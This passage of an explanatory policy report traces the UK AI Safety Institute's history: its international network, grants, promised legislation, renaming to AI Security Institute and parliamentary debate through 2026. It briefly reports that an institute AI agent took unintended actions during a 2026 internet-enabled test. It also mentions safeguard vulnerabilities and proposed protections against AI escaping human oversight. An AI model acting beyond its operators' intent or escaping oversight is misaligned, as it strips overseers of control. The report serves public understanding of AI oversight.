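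The United States hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, just after the two institutes published their joint report on Claude. The members adopted a mission statement with four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of AI development. Governments and private funders announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

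Specialists from Britain, Singapore and the United States had led a first joint test in time for the meeting. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so they did not have to ask a developer for access. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make false statements about a text it had just received. The purpose was to learn how teams in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results, rather than to examine the gravest dangers of AI. Later exercises were closer to the British institute's main interests, and in 2025 the institute led the cybersecurity part of a joint test of agents.

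In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the testing work more exactly and drops the word "safety", as the British institute's new name had done ten months earlier.

### Grants for protecting society

While the institute's model tests show what an AI system can do, its grants programme was for research on the wider setting in which such systems operate, or "systemic AI safety". AISI explained the term with the example of cyber attacks. An evaluation measures how much a model could help an attacker, while systemic research examines how vulnerable a country's critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to strengthen it. Systemic research also covers what might go wrong when hospitals, schools or banks come to depend on AI, and when agents from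 different developers interact.

Donelan had announced the programme on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, with up to £8.5 million in funding. Shahar Avin, a researcher on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was to lead it with Christopher Summerfield. The UK government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, gave the example of a project to limit the spread of fake images by intervening on the platforms that carry them instead of the models that generate them. Such a project could work even if a model's developer had no safeguards or was unaware of the institute.

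Labour kept the programme, with much the same research on offer, but changed the argument for it. Donelan had spoken mainly of making AI safe across society. When applications opened on 15 October, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* quoted Kyle saying that his focus was on speeding up the adoption of AI. He argued that public trust was central to that plan and that the research would help to earn it.

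The first phase was worth £4 million. Applicants had until 26 November to propose projects costing up to £200,000 each, and the institute expected to fund around 20. AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants* described the awards as exploratory or proof-of-concept grants lasting 12 months. Reviewers would shortlist proposals by mid-December, an expert panel would meet in early January, and successful teams had to be ready to start on 5 February 2025.

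Lead organisations had to be based in Britain but could have partners abroad. The institute hoped to hear from researchers it did not know or had underestimated, and to find ideas worth more money in later phases. The government had set aside the remaining £4.5 million for those phases but had given no dates. The first projects would start in February 2025 and run for a year, finishing long after the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

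## The promised law and the change of name

Labour first promised a law on AI testing while in opposition. In early 2024 Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that his party would replace the voluntary arrangements made at Bletchley Park with a "statutory code". Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported that companies would have to tell the government when they planned a system above a certain level of capability, test it with "independent oversight" and hand over all the test data. Kyle said that legislators had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

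In government, Labour repeated the promise in several forms. A law could have given the institute permanence, independence from ministers, or the power to make companies hand over their models, without giving it the other two. For example, an Act might stop a minister from closing the institute by announcement, while its staff still answered to that minister and had to ask companies for access. The table shows what Labour offered on each occasion.

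| Date | Occasion | Permanence | Independence | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Kyle's BBC interview | No | No | Share test data and give notice of powerful new systems |
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | No | No | Binding rules, no details |
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech | No | No | "Requirements", no details |
| 26 July 2024 | Kyle's statement to Parliament | Yes | No | Requirements, no details |
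| 6 November 2024 | Kyle at a Financial Times conference | Implied | Yes | Voluntary testing agreements to become binding |
| January 2025 | Reply to the Commons committee | Yes | No | Binding rules, but voluntary collaboration with the institute |
| 3 February 2025 | Kyle's statement to Parliament | No | No | Binding requirements that build on the Seoul commitments |

The BBC pledge concerned the companies' own tests. A company can share its test results without letting government scientists examine the model, so even this early and fairly detailed version did not clearly include compulsory access.

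The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, was vaguer. It promised that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The list of bills announced at the time did not include one on AI, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *UK’s new government makes moves on AI safety*. Nine days later Kyle told Parliament that the law would give the institute a "permanent remit". It would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models and would create no new rules for people who used AI.

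In November, Tech Monitor reported that Kyle planned to legislate the following year and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that the government funds but ministers do not run from day to day. He also said that the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed legal force for the leading developers. This version of the promised law went furthest and came closest to a power of access.

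The January version was weaker. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that ministers agreed with the committee on the need for AI legislation and again promised a consultation shortly, six months after Kyle first did so. They still intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, but now to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, which is hard to reconcile with making the testing agreements binding.

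Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published the same month, recommended that the government continue to support and grow the institute and expand its research on model evaluations, the foundations of AI safety and the resilience of society. In its response, the government repeated its promise to put the institute on a statutory footing.

By 3 February the government had narrowed its promise again. *The Government response to the Call for Views* (Kyle, 2025), a statement mostly about cyber security, still promised "binding requirements" for a handful of companies. It said the legislation would "strengthen the role" of the institute but did not mention a statutory footing, an arm's-length body or a consultation.

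### Arguments over the bill

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) set out the case for a narrow law, with many reservations. Its six authors included Rajkumar, a former senior adviser at DSIT. Staff of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed, although the editors noted that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

The paper argued for legislation mainly because of uncertainty about future models. In its view, the systems of 2024 posed too little risk to national security to justify strict rules. But companies were investing billions of dollars in more capable systems, and the government lacked the tools to identify and manage the dangers. The paper also observed that companies in other industries often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. The uneven response to the Seoul commitments supports this point.

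One difficulty was deciding which models the law should cover. The EU's AI Act used a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training, and an American executive order used 10^26. A proposed Californian law used a training cost of $100 million. These are all rough measures of danger, because training gets cheaper over time and someone could build a small model specifically to do harm. The Tony Blair Institute therefore advised Parliament to leave such figures to expert bodies, which could revise them without a new Act.

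Enforcement was a harder problem. Most AI development takes place outside Britain, so a rule that only delayed a model's British release would do little to make it safer. The paper said fines were unlikely to change companies' behaviour much. It also warned that if Britain demanded deep access to models, other countries might make similar demands, which would put trade secrets at risk.

They wanted the institute to be independent but not a regulator, because they thought companies cooperated with it as a trusted technical body. It would monitor companies' compliance and publish its findings, while others imposed the penalties. They suggested as a model the National Data Guardian, an adviser on health data who has statutory independence from the health department but no power to punish anyone. As a warning, they cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that was meant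 to become independent but never did, which they believed had made it less effective.

The objections about enforcement apply mainly to compulsory access. Parliament could make the institute permanent and independent without any American company's consent and without settling on a computing threshold. A short Act that did only this would have avoided most of the difficulties, though companies could still have refused a test.

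The paper proposed introducing the bill in early 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, when the result of the American election would be known. By the end of the summit, the government had neither introduced a bill nor opened the promised consultation.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 11 February 2025, at the end of the Paris summit, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the institute.

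According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on issues such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

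The government added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that other DSIT programmes dealt with those matters. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supported work on reducing bias and discrimination.

The press release did not list the danger of people losing control of an AI system, but Kyle kept it in the institute's remit in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He told the audience that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it might happen. He also said every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards.

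Kyle had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. He had begun the speech by citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a recent example of how suddenly AI can advance. Britain would share the results of these tests with its allies but could not discuss them in public. He also assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". In the press release, the speech, the letter to Onwurah and a later statement to Parliament, he did not mention the bill that was supposed to bind those companies.

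On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that government agencies would use its assistant, Claude. DSIT's new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, had arranged the partnership, and the government wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. DSIT was now promoting Anthropic's products as a source of growth while the institute, one of its directorates, tested them for dangers. This gave critics reasonable grounds to ask how independent the institute was, though it does not show that anyone softened a test.

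### Did the work change?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament, in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth, still the institute's chair, also said that it had focused on security from the start. But in the press release the government called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised", and the criminal misuse team was clearly an addition.

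Kyle's account was only partly right about bias. The Conservatives had included biased output in the institute's original remit, so Kyle was dropping part of that remit. But none of the institute's main published evaluations, the model tests of May, November and December 2024, had measured bias.

The Tony Blair Institute had warned in September 2024 against defining the AI Safety Institute's role solely in terms of national security. It argued that many risks depend on how people use a model and what other software they connect it to, which testing the model alone can miss. The AI Safety Institute's grants programme was meant to fill that gap.

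The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the renaming for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), focused on the new partnership with the defence laboratory and argued that frontier models were themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and might extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to the models being approved for military use too early. She thought the evaluators had to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

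The institute's founding rule against declaring a model safe gives some protection against premature approval, although a defence ministry might still treat a reassuring test result as approval. Khlaaf's demand for insulation from industry is harder to meet, because the institute could not test unreleased models without the companies' cooperation.

The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle's claim of continuity. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably act as people intend. This is AI safety in the older sense, and it goes well beyond crime and espionage. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the fund's backers, so the project was also the kind of industry partnership that worried Khlaaf.

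The institute also continued to study agents and publish results. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) cited the institute's May 2026 finding that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, said one reason the government had set up the institute was to strengthen "security and alignment" before release.

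His statement also covered a failure by the institute. In the summer of 2026 one of its AI agents took actions its operators had not intended, during a test in which staff had deliberately given it internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It then began tightening its limits on internet access and introducing real-time monitoring of its evaluations. A body that had narrowed its work to criminals and hostile states would have had less reason to run such tests.

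### The bill in late 2026

The institute grew without the promised Act. In October 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that it had more than 100 technical specialists, compared with just over 30 in May 2024. By then Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, had abolished DSIT, the department the institute once belonged to. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported in September that parts of DSIT had still not been placed elsewhere. The institute kept its name and its work, which shows that strong ministerial support can keep such a body going without a statute, though its survival still depended on that support.

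The latest King's Speech, on 13 May 2026 while Starmer was still in office, did not include a separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The government instead spread its AI measures among other bills. One of these, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions, according to DLA Piper's *UK the King’s Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026).

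Parliamentary pressure for a law grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for new legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it. That would have been much broader than anything Kyle had proposed.

Narayan was unconvinced and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that the minister was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument also does little to address models that companies train abroad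 and offer to British users.

On 12 October Narayan (2026) took a somewhat different line, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would consider adding protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. These protections might deal with AI systems that escape human oversight and with the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

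A few days later the government proposed a new clause for that bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and order them to run their own tests, with sanctions for refusal. The law could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposed the clause and objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine it. If her description is accurate, ministers were seeking a stronger power over companies than Kyle had ever spelled out, but they were doing so through a cyber security law and without giving the institute a new status.

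In November a Commons committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power to access models and of any power to halt their release. The committee praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would give early access, report incidents, or act when the institute judged a model more dangerous than they did.

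On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law. He was speaking on the BBC programme on which Kyle had promised one almost three years earlier. Reynolds argued that no country could pass such a law alone and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Officials feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

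Smith cited some evidence on the risk that Reynolds described. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a law on frontier models, so its higher figure is consistent with regulation reducing access somewhat, but European rules differ from British ones in many other ways. The case of Mythos 5.1 had also shown that the institute could lose early access without any British law.

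Reynolds's argument was about compelling companies. It gave no reason to withhold the permanent remit that Kyle had promised the institute in July 2024.
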